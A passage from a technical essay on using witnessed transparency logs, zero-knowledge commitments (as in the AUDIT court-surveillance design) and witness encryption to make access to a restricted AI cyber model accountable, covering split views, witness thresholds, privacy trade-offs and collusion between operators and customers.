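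A mismatched root hash proves that something in an AI log changed, but a bit flipped by a cosmic ray can look the same as deliberate tampering. An operator caught altering its log could blame a faulty disk, and it would have no second log to fall back on. The access rules should therefore set out in advance what happens after a failure. For example, the operator might have to suspend the restricted model until an outside auditor has compared the damaged log with earlier copies.

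### Split views

Suppose an intruder's call is entry 900 in an AI operator's log. The operator builds a second version of the log that omits this entry. It shows the original to the customer whose account the intruder used, and the altered version to the auditor. Both versions have valid signatures, and both pass every consistency check because neither reader sees a root from the other version. Engineers call this a split view, and Certificate Transparency still has no standard defence against it.

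One remedy is gossip, in which readers compare the roots they have received. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the log's operator showed two histories. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, confirms that a monitor can detect this. But the monitor doesn't have the certificate, so it can't tell from the roots whether the certificate authority took part. Similarly, gossip could prove that an AI operator kept two logs but not show which call the operator had hidden.

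Gossip also requires readers who can contact each other. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable chatbot transcripts, has a user's own devices exchange roots over an encrypted channel. *Fortress* (2026) uses people's existing contacts in a messaging app. Neither fits a restricted cyber model very well, since a customer may have only one device connected to the model and may not want other customers to know it has access.

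Witnesses avoid this because each one signs a root only after checking a proof that it extends the last root that witness signed. A witness has to store only one root for each log, which makes it practical for volunteers to run one. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, added witnesses to a public directory of encryption keys and found that they delayed each new root by less than a second. Witnesses also include the time in their signatures, so a reader can tell when an operator is serving an old root to hide recent entries.

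Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that witnesses don't read entries. They therefore can't object to an improper call, but not reading entries is an advantage when the entries are secret. A rival government could run a witness for an American AI company's log and learn only how many entries it had and when it grew.

### How many signatures to require

A dishonest witness can sign both versions of a split log, or it can refuse to sign anything and leave readers without a valid root.

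Suppose a log has four witnesses, A, B, C and D, and D is working with the operator. If readers accept two signatures, the operator can show one version to A and another to B and C, and have D sign both. The versions then have two and three signatures, so readers accept both. If readers require three signatures, two versions would need six in total, but A, B and C sign once each and D signs twice, which makes only five. D can't block the log either, because the other three signatures are enough. If readers require all four, the operator still can't get two versions accepted, but D can stop the log by refusing to sign.

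Now let there be n witnesses, of whom d are dishonest, and let readers require k signatures. The honest witnesses supply n − d signatures and the dishonest ones up to 2d, for a total of n + d. Two accepted versions need 2k. The rule is therefore safe if

- 2k > n + d, so that nobody can get two versions accepted, and
- k ≤ n − d, so that the honest witnesses are enough on their own.

Both can hold only if n is more than 3d. The best choice is the smallest whole number above 2n/3, which Möller derived on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project.

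| Witnesses | Signatures to require | Dishonest witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 | 11 | 4 |

A simple majority gives much less protection than it appears to. If five of eight witnesses must sign, two dishonest witnesses are enough for the log to create a split view. The log shows each version to three of the six honest witnesses, and the two dishonest ones sign both, so each version gets five signatures. Dahlberg (2025) suggested that Sigsum users require eight of fifteen witnesses. Möller pointed out that an attacker would then need to compromise only the log and one witness. Dahlberg answered that monitors could follow a stricter rule than users.

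That answer works if the two requirements together exceed n + d. Valsorda gives an example in which readers need three signatures out of ten and monitors need eight. The sum is eleven, so any three witnesses and any eight must have at least one in common. The protection fails if the only shared witness is dishonest, so monitors would need nine signatures to tolerate one dishonest witness.

Readers and monitors also have to choose their witnesses from the same list. Niels Möller (2022) observed in an earlier message to the Sigsum mailing list that if a customer trusts one group of witnesses and the auditor trusts an entirely separate one, the operator can show each group a different log and no honest witness will notice.

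The arithmetic assumes that witnesses fail independently. Transparency.dev reported 15 special-purpose witness devices held by trusted custodians, but one team, TrustFabric at Google, is responsible for all of them. Möller noted that a malicious software update could take over all 15 as easily as one. Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses, one of which belongs to Geomys, the directory's operator. A dishonest Geomys could sign two different histories and show one to each of the other witnesses. An AI operator's own signature should therefore never count towards the total. Witnesses that the same government can compel should probably count as one.

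### When the entries are private

The log of a restricted AI model would be full of secrets, unlike web certificates, which are public documents. Encrypted messaging has a similar problem. When someone sends a message on Signal, the app gets the recipient's public key from Signal's server, and a compromised server could supply an attacker's key instead. A public log of everyone's keys would expose the substitution, but it would also reveal users' phone numbers. Plain hashes wouldn't hide the numbers, because they are easy to guess.

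Key transparency solves this with a verifiable random function, which behaves like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Anyone can check a result with the matching public key. An outsider has to ask the server which entry belongs to a phone number, and the server can limit how many lookups each person makes.

Signal introduced such a log in August 2026. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes two kinds of check. Auditors confirm that each new version of the log extends the last, using data that hides the phone numbers and keys. They can't tell whether a recorded key is the right one, so each user's app regularly looks up the user's own number and warns the user if it finds a key it doesn't recognize. The app requires recent signatures from all three auditors, one each at Signal, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits. According to Trail of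 Bits (2026), a malicious server could show different users different versions of the log for at most a week before warnings appeared. Because all three signatures are required, one honest auditor is enough to prevent a lasting split, but a failure at any one auditor disables automatic verification.

WhatsApp has a similar system, described in Meunier and Galicer's *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. Cloudflare signs each version of WhatsApp's key directory only once, then checks in a slower second step that the change from the previous version was valid.

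These systems work because each entry concerns someone who knows what it should contain. Alice knows which phones are hers, so she can recognize a fraudulent key that her friend Bob could mistake for the key from a new phone.

### Who would refuse an unlogged answer

AI calls have no equivalent of the browser, which can reject a certificate that lacks proof of logging. A certificate is useful only if other people's software accepts it, while an exploit works on its target whether or not anyone logged the call that produced it. Someone who obtained the exploit improperly also benefits from the lack of a record. AI calls are therefore like Fina's certificates when used with programs that did not require proof of logging.

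Approved customers could fill part of the gap by having their software reject any answer that arrives without an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures. Like signed receipts, this would protect only those customers' own calls and do nothing about an employee who uses the model unofficially.

The services that an AI agent contacts could also serve as witnesses. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what the agent did, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a transparency log. A cloud company could also refuse to let a security firm test its systems unless the firm proves that the operator logged the call. This would cover only people who are already cooperating, because attackers don't ask for permission.

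The remaining candidate is the server that runs the model. The web is moving towards a comparable arrangement for certificates. In the IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a certificate consists of the authority's signature, signatures from outside parties and an inclusion proof. Google (2026), which is already testing the design in Chrome, says that an authority can't issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. A certificate is useless without its inclusion proof, but an exploit written by an AI model would still work without one. The server therefore has to log each answer before releasing it, and outsiders would need some way to confirm that it does.

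### Who would look for misuse

Website owners search the logs for their own names. A customer of a restricted model could likewise search for calls made under its authorization, which would reveal a stolen password or an employee selling access. A busy security team can't remember whether it made each of last week's 3,000 calls, so it would need software that keeps all the requests the customer signed and compares them with the log. The software could report only the differences, since Cloudflare's experience suggests that a monitor that raises too many alerts is nearly as bad as none.

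The officers who approve access could watch the log for authorization records that carry their own signatures. An officer who finds a record she didn't sign would know that someone else has her key.

The owners of attacked systems have the most at stake, but they will struggle to check the log because they may not know that a model was involved, let alone which one. Applicants for public grants have a clearer starting point. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs signed records for a public agency that uses AI to help score applications. An applicant knows that the agency made a decision and can ask for the record behind it.

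Some calls, such as research runs, internal tests and maintenance, belong to no customer, so nobody outside the company would recognize them as wrong. Fina's certificates also came from internal tests, but they named 1.1.1.1, which had an outside owner who could object. A regulator or an auditor with access to the full entries would have to monitor internal AI calls, and would still see only what the operator wrote down. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that a public record of a model's input and output does little on its own to show that the output is trustworthy.

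### What to publish

An operator can choose how much of the log outsiders see, and each choice gives something away.

| What the operator publishes | What outsiders can check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed roots only | Whether a log they see later matches the one fixed at the time | How many calls there were, and when |
| Counts by type of user or purpose | Whether use is growing as the operator said it would | Unusual activity in small groups |
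| Hashed entries | Whether the log contains their own calls, and no others in their name | When each unnamed customer was active |
| Full authorization records | Who had access, for what purpose, and who approved it | Customers' names, systems under test, open investigations |

Even publishing only the roots reveals how much a model is used, because a signed root normally includes the number of entries. When a model has only about 20 customers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did at its release, outsiders can easily interpret a jump of 5,000 calls on the night after a well-known company reports a break-in. The operator could publish at fixed times and add dummy entries to hide the real volume. The auditor would then need a way to tell dummies from real calls, because otherwise the operator could disguise real calls as dummies.

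Publishing counts is especially risky for investigations. If a category contains a single police unit and its weekly total rises from zero to 300, the people it is investigating may infer that they are under investigation. Broader categories reduce this risk. The operator also needs to prove that the totals match the log, since it could otherwise publish any number.

Hashed entries let customers do their own monitoring, but the choice of what to hash matters. A verifiable random function always gives the same result for the same input, so if the operator applied it to the customer's name alone, outsiders could follow one unnamed customer from call to call and perhaps work out who it was. Adding the date to the input would give each customer a new label every day, and the customer could ask for its own labels. The log could also be small enough for a customer to download. Entries in Valsorda's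 directory take 96 bytes, and at that size a million calls a day would add up to about 35 GB a year.

Entries like these should contain nothing readable, because nobody can remove them afterwards. Valsorda's log holds only hashes of the encryption keys, partly so that nobody can permanently plant an offensive message in it. If a user asks for deletion, the directory can stop confirming which entries were theirs. The operator has to keep the originals safe, though, because a monitor can't tell a lost original from one the operator refuses to show.

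Publishing full authorization records would benefit the public most, because people could see who gets access and on what grounds. It would also give attackers a list of systems under test. Certificate Transparency caused a milder form of this problem when it made the names of companies' internal servers publicly searchable.

Delaying disclosure resolves much of the conflict. The operator could publish a commitment to each authorization record on the day the officers sign it, then open the commitment 90 days after the authorization ends. By then, the customer should have repaired its systems. Some investigations will last longer than 90 days, and agencies will ask for exceptions. If the log shows how many commitments are still closed after their due date, outsiders can at least see whether exceptions are becoming routine.

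## Proving that secret uses followed the rules

Some uses of a restricted model have to stay secret for much longer than 90 days. A power company that searches its grid for flaws may need years to replace the affected equipment, and a military user may never agree to disclose an operation. Outsiders can still get evidence that such uses followed the rules if the people involved publish cryptographic commitments to what they did and prove in zero knowledge that the commitments are consistent with each other. AUDIT, which MIT researchers built for secret surveillance orders in US courts, is probably the most detailed design of this kind.

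Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, American judges can order a technology company to hand over a suspect's data. They often seal the order, which hides it from the public for a time, and forbid the company to tell the suspect. Google received 27,850 requests for data from US law enforcement in 2016, as Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) note in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget many of their sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with details such as the kind of data and the suspected crime. AUDIT, the system proposed in the paper, extends that cover sheet with cryptography.

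### One order through AUDIT

Everyone involved posts to a public log that nobody can edit. Suppose an agency wants a fraud suspect's email.

1. A judge approves the request and signs an order. She posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal ends. She can add details from Smith's cover sheet if they seem safe to publish.
2. The agency sends the order to the email company. It also posts a commitment to its request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
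3. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request with the agency's commitment. It then hands over the data and posts a commitment to what it sent, with a proof that it sent only what the order covered.
4. When the seal ends, anyone can ask the judge to open her commitment. If she thinks the order should stay secret, she has to refuse openly.

The proof in step 2 shows that the judge's order and the agency's request give the same email address for the suspect. The judge publishes c₁ = H(r₁, m₁), where r₁ is a random number and m₁ is the address in her order. The agency publishes c₂ = H(r₂, m₂), where m₂ is the address in its request. The agency then proves that it knows values of r₁, m₁, r₂ and m₂ that produce c₁ and c₂, and that m₁ = m₂. It needs r₁ to do this, so the judge includes r₁ in the secret order. If she published it instead, anyone could guess addresses and check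 them against c₁.

In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With AUDIT, a forger would also need a matching commitment from a judge.

A proof that identifies a single order can reveal which judge approved the surveillance, and when. The agency can instead prove that its request matches some order on a longer list, such as all orders from the past month. Even a commitment alone may reveal too much in a district with little crime, where a gang could take any new order as a warning. In that case, the judge can sign as an unnamed member of a group of courts.

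### Opening the record later

The end date lets outsiders notice when the court has forgotten an order. But nobody can open a commitment after losing the document or the random number. Frankle and colleagues' simplest proof shows that whoever posted a commitment knew its contents that day, which rules out posting a meaningless string as a placeholder. It doesn't show that the court will still have the file ten years later, so the court could split a backup copy among several trustees.

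Redaction causes another problem, which Carboni (2018) pointed out in the mailing-list post *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. Courts black out company names before they release decisions, so the released document no longer matches its hash. The court could solve this by making separate commitments for the company, the dates, the target and the reasoning, then opening most of them and leaving the name closed.

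Anyone can copy the log and keep it, so the commitments may have to withstand decades of improvements in computing. For the most sensitive records, Frankle and colleagues suggest commitments whose contents would stay hidden even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Their prototype used SHA-256, which doesn't give that guarantee.

### Adding up cases without sharing them

AUDIT uses secure multiparty computation to let the public learn how much surveillance there is, because proofs about individual orders don't reveal the total. In this method, several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another.

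Suppose one judge issued 4 orders and another issued 7, and three trustees need to find the total. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 104 counts as 4. The first judge splits her 4 into three numbers that look random, 61, 25 and 18, and sends one to each trustee. The second does the same with his 7, using 33, 90 and 84. Each trustee adds the two numbers they received, and the results are 94, 15 and 2. These add up to 111, which counts as 11, the right total. Even two trustees working together couldn't work out either judge's number.

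In AUDIT, the trustees are the twelve regional US courts of appeals. Each judge sends one share to each court and can then go offline. The judges' numbers stay secret as long as at least one court is honest and nobody has broken into its server.

Frankle and colleagues compared this hierarchy with a flat protocol, in which all the judges take part in the whole computation. They also tested a simpler method with two helpers. The first gives each judge a random number to disguise her figure, the second adds up the disguised figures, and the first then removes the disguise from the total. The method is safe only if the two helpers don't collude.

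| Method for computing a total | Judges | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two helpers | 400 | just under 75 seconds |
| Flat | 300 | nearly 8 minutes |
| Twelve appeals courts | 1,000 | under 20 seconds |

The flat protocol's work grows with the square of the number of judges, while the hierarchy's grows in proportion to the number of judges. There are about 900 federal judges, so the hierarchy is fast enough for the whole system. But the researchers ran all the parties on one 16-core computer with made-up data, and the 20 seconds covers only the appeals courts' work after the shares arrive. Courts in different cities would also have to wait for each other's messages.

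Other questions take far longer to answer. Counting the courts that ordered Google to hand over data more than ten times took about as long with the hierarchical protocol for nearly 250 judges as with the flat protocol for 35, and large runs took tens of minutes. That would still be fast enough for a report published twice a year, and more frequent totals would reveal more about particular investigations.

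### What the proofs cost

Each zero-knowledge proof is only 287 bytes long, not counting the commitments it refers to. Checking one is quick, but the checker needs a key whose size depends on what the proof covers.

| What the proof shows | Time to check | Size of the checking key |
|---|---|---|
| The poster knows what is in a commitment | a few milliseconds | 10.6 KB |
| Two commitments hide the same thing | a few milliseconds | 20.8 KB |
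| A commitment matches one of 100 others | 40 milliseconds | 1.0 MB |
| A commitment matches one of 1,000 others | 338 milliseconds | 10.2 MB |

Making a proof is much slower. It took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and needed another key of several hundred megabytes. That delay is acceptable for a surveillance order, which often takes hours or days of paperwork anyway. The tests only covered messages of up to 1,232 bytes (roughly 200 words), and many requests to an AI model are longer.

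The keys also have to come from somebody trustworthy, because anyone who knows the random numbers behind them can produce convincing proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the keys together. As long as at least one participant honestly destroys its random numbers, the others can't use theirs to forge proofs. A rival state would have no reason to trust keys made entirely by American institutions, but it could help generate the keys and destroy its own random numbers.

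### When agency and company cheat together

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology alone can force log entries to match real events. In designing AUDIT, they assume that courts follow the protocol, though courts may be forgetful or curious about each other's cases. They treat agencies and companies as potentially dishonest and rely on them to watch each other. If an agency commits to one request and sends a different one, the company can see this and tell the judge. If the company posts nothing, or something false, the agency can see that. The agency could also post a second commitment to the data it received, so that the public could detect a mismatch.

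None of this works if the agency and the company collude. They can log nothing, or post a false account in which every proof is valid, and outsiders couldn't tell. Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge, who should ask for the matching log entries when the data is presented as evidence. Intelligence agencies may never bring their data to a trial, so this check would often not apply to them.

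In *SAMPL* (2019), Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues doubted that companies would report an agency, since they might fear retaliation. *SAMPL* adds an independent "Enforcer", perhaps an inspector general's office, that every request and reply must pass through. The Enforcer checks that the request stays within the order's dates and names the right account. It then checks that the company's reply contains only messages from that account and period. It sees pseudonyms and encrypted messages, so it doesn't learn who the suspect is or what the suspect wrote. To make this possible, every email user has to sign a Merkle root for each batch of messages, in case a court ever asks for them.

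Panwar and colleagues also criticize AUDIT's proofs for showing only that an agency knows what the order contains, not that it complied. That is too harsh, because the equality proof shows that the request and the order concern the same account. But they are right that a proof about commitments doesn't control what the two parties send each other, whereas the Enforcer inspects those messages.

The Enforcer took less than two seconds per transaction in a test with made-up data for 500 people, according to *Keeping Government Out of Your Business* in Communications of the ACM. It can't handle searches that investigators improvise, such as looking for a keyword in encrypted messages. SAMPL also relies on the agency and the company not bypassing it together.

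### Adoption since 2018

AUDIT doesn't seem to have reached a courtroom. In 2018 the researchers were exploring a prototype with individual federal judges, MIT News reported, and Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace it. MIT's project page, *AUDIT*, lists the paper but no pilot. The inventors of SAMPL obtained a further patent, *Scalable auditability of monitoring* (2025), but that doesn't show that anyone uses it. The Defense Department may be a likelier user. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) says the department was developing zero-knowledge proofs for information that needs the highest secrecy but whose existence and accuracy somebody still has to prove.

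Agencies may not adopt a cryptographic method even when it is fast enough to use. Since 2011, members of Congress have asked how often Section 702, a surveillance programme aimed at foreigners abroad, picks up Americans' messages. The agencies hold the messages but often don't know where the other person in a conversation lives. Email companies know roughly where their users are, but not whose messages the agencies have. Kulshrestha and Mayer (2022), in *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, designed a joint computation that would combine the two sets of records and reveal only totals, and found it fast enough for the programme's scale. In 2017 the Director of National Intelligence had called an estimate infeasible and said he would welcome advice. The agencies had still not published an estimate when campaigners wrote to a later director, Avril Haines, according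 to Restore the Fourth's *The NSA Promised a Public Estimate of Section 702 Surveillance*.

### The same scheme for an AI model

Frankle and colleagues suggest that their design could also cover clinical trials, secret government spending and the court that oversees intelligence surveillance. The design also fits the 30-day example, where the customer might be a power company that wants to test its own control systems.

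| Role in AUDIT | Who plays it |
|---|---|
| Judge | The two officers who sign the authorization record |
| Agency | The power company, which makes the calls |
| Company | The operator, which runs the model and returns the answers |
| Public | The auditor and anyone else who reads the log |

The example's weak point is that both officers acting as judge work for the operator, whereas AUDIT relies on an independent court. At least one signature should come from outside the operator, perhaps from a regulator. Anthropic and the US government already vet members of the Specialized tier together, so each could supply one of the signatures, though a rival state would not trust either of them.

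The officers post a commitment to each authorization record, and the operator posts one to each call before it releases the answer. Let c be the commitment to one call, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the commitments to all the authorization records that officers posted before it. The operator has to prove this statement:

*I know a call record q, an authorization record a, random numbers r and s, and a position i from 1 to n, such that:*

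- *c = H(r, q) and Aᵢ = H(s, a);*
- *q and a name the same user, whose signature on q is valid;*
- *every target in q is on the list of systems in a;*
- *the time in q lies between the start and end dates in a;*
- *both officers' signatures on a are valid;*
- *the serial number of a was not on the public list of revoked authorizations when the operator posted c.*

Readers learn that some valid authorization covered the call, but not whose it was or which systems the customer tested. If the serial numbers are random, readers who see a revocation learn only that somebody's authorization ended.

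The call record should be short and list the user, targets and time. The operator can keep the prompt and answer under separate commitments. Someone then has to check that the record describes the call correctly. The customer can do this for its own calls and sign the record to show that it accepted the description.

Computing time is a bigger problem here than it was for the courts. If a customer makes 3,000 calls in a week and each proof takes two minutes, the proofs take 100 hours on a computer like the one Frankle and colleagues used. The statement to be proved also includes signature checks, which they didn't test. Newer software should be faster, and one proof could cover many calls. The operator could also add the proofs overnight, since only the commitments have to come before the answers.

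With joint totals, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could publish the combined number of calls that targeted power grids without showing each other their customers. AUDIT assumes that courts enter the right numbers, but each AI company would have to prove that its number matches its log.

Collusion is easier here than in the surveillance case. The operator earns money from the customer, so both may prefer to keep quiet about a test that went beyond the approved list. An employee who uses the model without permission doesn't need a partner, because they make the request and control the reply. Designs that block access until a record exists are meant to prevent these unrecorded uses.

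### When the rule is secret too

The statement above is public, but the records are not. Sometimes the rule itself is secret, as the White House's framework for frontier models still was in September 2026.

In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), Goldwasser and Park showed that an agency can prove that secret records follow a secret rule. A protocol by Joshua Kroll, analysed in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018), illustrates the idea. In its simple form, the authority commits to a rule y in advance. For each case, it commits to the facts x and the decision z, and proves that f(x, y) = z, where f is a public procedure for applying a rule to facts. Readers never see the rule, but they can tell that the authority used the one it had committed to.

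In Goldwasser and Park's system, nobody can backdate a record, and the records and rules stay hidden even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The system also covers accountable deletion of records. In one variant, an agency that breaks a rule must pay a fee, and the records stay secret.

But proving that a decision is consistent with a secret rule doesn't show that the rule is acceptable. If the secret rule y is "allow every call", then f(x, y) gives "allowed" for every x, and every proof is valid. Goldwasser and Park open with a passage from Kafka about people who trust their nobles to apply the secret laws scrupulously, but find it painful to live under laws they don't know. Their proofs would justify that trust, but people still wouldn't know the laws. In *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs, Hicks (2023) makes the related point that a system can work as intended and still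 apply harmful norms.

In practice, secret rules affect outsiders as well as officials. This weakens one possible defence of such rules, that they bind only officials, who can read them. Dorf on Law's *Secret Law* (2013) considers that defence in discussing surveillance rulings. In 2014 the US surveillance court refused to let a company see earlier rulings that government lawyers had cited against it, according to Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of Secret Law*. A security firm that lost access to a restricted model under an unpublished rule would have the same difficulty contesting the decision.

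A commitment to a secret rule is still useful because it stops the authority from quietly rewriting the rule after a scandal or applying a different one to a favoured company. The authority could also prove that the secret rule meets some public minimum, such as never allowing a call without two signatures. Bamberger and colleagues discuss such proofs about the properties of secret government algorithms. The public would first have to settle the minimum openly.

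Legal reformers want firmer limits on secret law. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) proposes a statute to restrict it, and a Brennan Center for Justice report discusses time limits, independent oversight, an index of secret laws and categories of law that should never be secret. A transparency log could hold such an index, with a commitment to each rule, the date it took effect and the date the government must publish it.

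## Making access impossible without a record

An agency and a company can defeat AUDIT by colluding to exchange data without logging it. Accountable access is meant to prevent this by keeping the data unreadable until somebody shows that a matching entry is on a public log. Researchers developed the idea mainly for police access to encrypted messages. It is harder to apply to AI models, because decrypting a message reveals only that message, while anyone who decrypts a model can keep using it without leaving any further record.

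### Trustees who check the log first

In transparent decryption, several trustees share a decryption key and use their shares only after they have seen the request in a log. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols*, describe a minimal version. Suppose a customer of an AI operator keeps its old prompts in encrypted form, and five trustees hold shares of the key, any three of which are enough to decrypt. An investigator who wants to read one prompt goes through four steps:

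1. The investigator posts a request, R, which contains the encrypted prompt, to a log kept as a Merkle tree.
2. The log's operator supplies the new root, h′, with an inclusion proof that R is in the log. It also gives each trustee a consistency proof that the log extends h, the last root that trustee saw.
3. Each trustee checks both proofs. If they are correct, the trustee applies its key share to R, returns the result and replaces h with h′.
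4. The investigator combines three of these results and reads the prompt.

A trustee stores only h, its key share and a signing key, so a dedicated chip or a small program run by a charity could act as one.

The signing key lets the customer check that the trustees saw the same log it did. The customer sends a fresh random number, each trustee signs that number together with h, and the customer checks that h belongs to the log it is reading. This exposes an investigator who showed the trustees a private copy of the log. The customer needs replies from three of the five trustees, because any three must include at least one of the three who decrypted the prompt.

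The scheme guarantees that if a customer's secret gets out, and the customer can read the log and verify its proofs, the log will contain the request to decrypt it. This holds even if the log's operator is dishonest. A customer who can't get access to the log should assume that somebody has decrypted its data. Cheval and colleagues proved the guarantee with ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols automatically. Their proof modelled the log's Merkle tree, which earlier proofs about such protocols had simplified to a list.

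The trustees have to be honest, though. Three dishonest trustees out of five could decrypt everything without a trace, and three who refused to cooperate could block every request. The minimal version also grants any logged request, whoever made it, so for a restricted capability the trustees would also have to check for a valid authorization record.

### What a warrant has to satisfy

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, wanted a system without a master key that opens every message, even one split among several parties. They consider such a key untenable because a thief could use it to decrypt messages without leaving evidence. Using a stolen signing key does leave evidence, such as the false certificates that exposed the break-in at DigiNotar.

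Their design involves users, a judge, a law enforcement agency and a public ledger that holds no secrets. Three functions, fixed in advance, describe what the agency may do with a warrant w:

- p(w) is the policy check. It equals 1 if the system allows warrants of this kind.
- t(w) is the information about the warrant that everyone gets to see.
- θ(w, meta) is the scope check. It equals 1 if the warrant covers a message with the metadata meta, such as its sender, recipient and date.

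Suppose the policy allows only warrants that name one account and last at most 60 days. Then p(w) is 1 for a 30-day warrant on Bob's account and 0 for a warrant on everyone in his city. The published t(w) might give the court, the suspected crime and the duration, but leave out Bob's name. θ is 1 for messages to or from Bob in those 30 days. A fourth function checks that the metadata is correct, since Bob could otherwise escape the warrant by using a false address.

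After the judge signs a warrant, it gives no access until the agency activates it by publishing t(w) and a proof that p(w) = 1. A corrupt judge and a corrupt agency can still approve improper surveillance, but only if they publish t(w) and stay within the policy. Green and colleagues stress that the aim is to detect abuse quickly and then issue new keys, not to make abuse impossible.

### Messages sent after the warrant

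Green and colleagues give two schemes. The first, which they call prospective, covers only messages sent after the agency activates a warrant. It uses non-interactive secure computation, in which one party posts an encrypted input and anyone else can reply with a single message that combines it with their own input. The first party then learns the result of an agreed calculation and nothing else about the other person's input.

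Here the agency's input is its list of active warrants, and the sender's input is the message m with its metadata. The result is m if θ equals 1 for at least one active warrant, and 0 otherwise. When Alice writes to Bob, the following happens:

1. The agency has already posted its encrypted list of warrants, along with t(w) for each. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the judge signed every warrant, that every warrant passes the policy check and that the published information is accurate.
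2. Alice's app fetches the latest post and checks the proof.
3. The app encrypts her message twice. Bob can open the first copy with his key as usual. The second is the reply to the agency's post.
4. The app adds a zero-knowledge proof that both copies contain the same message. Bob's app rejects any message without a valid proof.
5. The agency runs the calculation on the second copy. If a warrant covers the message, the agency can read it. If not, it gets 0.

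Alice can't tell whether any warrant covers Bob. The agency can't use a new warrant on her old messages, because her app prepared each one for the list in force at the time.

This protection requires phones to fetch every update to the list, and each message requires a calculation that grows with the number of active warrants. Green and colleagues describe the general tools for this as very inefficient, though they have a more efficient version for warrants that name specific users.

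### Messages sent before the warrant

After a terrorist attack, investigators usually want to read messages the suspects have already sent. Allowing this safely is much harder, because nobody knew there would be an investigation when Alice wrote to Bob. An ordinary key that could open any past message would be a master key to everyone's messages.

Green and colleagues' second scheme, the retrospective one, uses witness encryption instead. The sender encrypts a message to a statement rather than to a person, and anyone who has a proof of the statement, called a witness, can decrypt it. A puzzle-setter could encrypt a prize code to the statement "this sudoku has a solution", and whoever solved the sudoku could read the code. For a message with metadata meta, the statement is:

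*There is a warrant w, a judge's signature on it, and a ledger entry with a proof of publication, such that:*

- *the signature is valid;*
- *p(w) = 1 and θ(w, meta) = 1;*
- *the entry contains t(w), and the proof shows that it is on the ledger.*

The agency can't produce this witness until it has published the entry, so no master key is necessary.

Ordinary witness encryption isn't strong enough here, because it guarantees that the message stays hidden only when the statement is false. The statement above is always true, because some string of digits would be a valid signature on a suitable warrant even if no judge ever signs one. The scheme therefore needs *extractable* witness encryption, which guarantees that anyone who learns something about the message must have a witness.

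Green and colleagues proved that secure retrospective systems can't avoid this demanding tool, because any such system already contains a form of it. Sending a message through the system encrypts it, and running the agency's access procedure decrypts it. The witness is a record showing that the agency requested a warrant, activated it in public and passed the system's checks. If somebody could read the message without such a record, they would have bypassed the public log, so the system would not be secure.

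The theorem covers only one kind of statement, tied to the system's own ledger and rules. Existing methods can handle some simple statements, and they might be enough if one organization ran the ledger and the rules were simple. But an intruder who took over that organization could gain access without leaving a record. Green and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a retrospective system with meaningful security was impractical with known techniques.

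### How practical this is in late 2026

Witness encryption has advanced a great deal since September 2026. Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups*, constructed it for every statement whose witness a computer can check efficiently. OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra found the main results, using a general strategy the two researchers suggested. The method was impractical because encrypting one 100-bit key for a realistic statement would take more than 110 billion GiB, according to Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026), in *Praxis*.

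Tse and colleagues published a scheme called Praxis in November. It needs 7.88 GiB for the same task, and encryption takes seconds on a laptop with about 12 GB of free memory. Decryption also takes seconds once the user has a short cryptographic proof that they know a witness. Praxis is extractable, which Hair and Sahai had not shown for their scheme. The statement can be that a program written in an ordinary language such as Rust accepts an input, so the program could include p, t, θ and the check of the ledger.

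Praxis hides a list of small secret integers in the ciphertext. Anyone can combine the published values, but a useful combination still contains unknown sums of those integers. A combination built from a real witness contains only one such sum, which a computer can find in about 700 million steps. Without a witness, an attacker has to guess four of these sums at once, which takes about 2¹⁰¹ operations.

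Data size is one of several obstacles that remain for police access. Each message has its own metadata and so needs its own ciphertext, so a person who sent 100 messages in a day would produce 788 GiB of data. Using one key for all of a user's messages that day would reduce this to 7.88 GiB, which is still far too much for a phone app.

Praxis also relies on a one-time setup with a secret that somebody has to destroy. Anyone who kept the secret could create false proofs and decrypt every message without touching the ledger, so the secret would be another master key. Several institutions could reduce this risk by running the setup together, as Frankle and colleagues proposed for AUDIT.

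The ledger is another weak point. In a witnessed log, witnesses' signatures on a root serve as proof of publication. If enough witnesses signed a root that nobody else saw, the agency could decrypt messages with an entry that counted as published but that the public never had a chance to read.

Researchers also have less experience with witness encryption than with older cryptography. The security proof for Praxis treats its mathematical groups and hash functions as idealized objects. Several earlier schemes have been broken, including one from 2026 with ciphertexts of about 338 TiB, whose own designers found an attack that works for some types of statement. Retrospective access without a master key is now within reach, but it is too bulky for messaging and too new to trust with everyone's mail.

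### The dispute over building it at all

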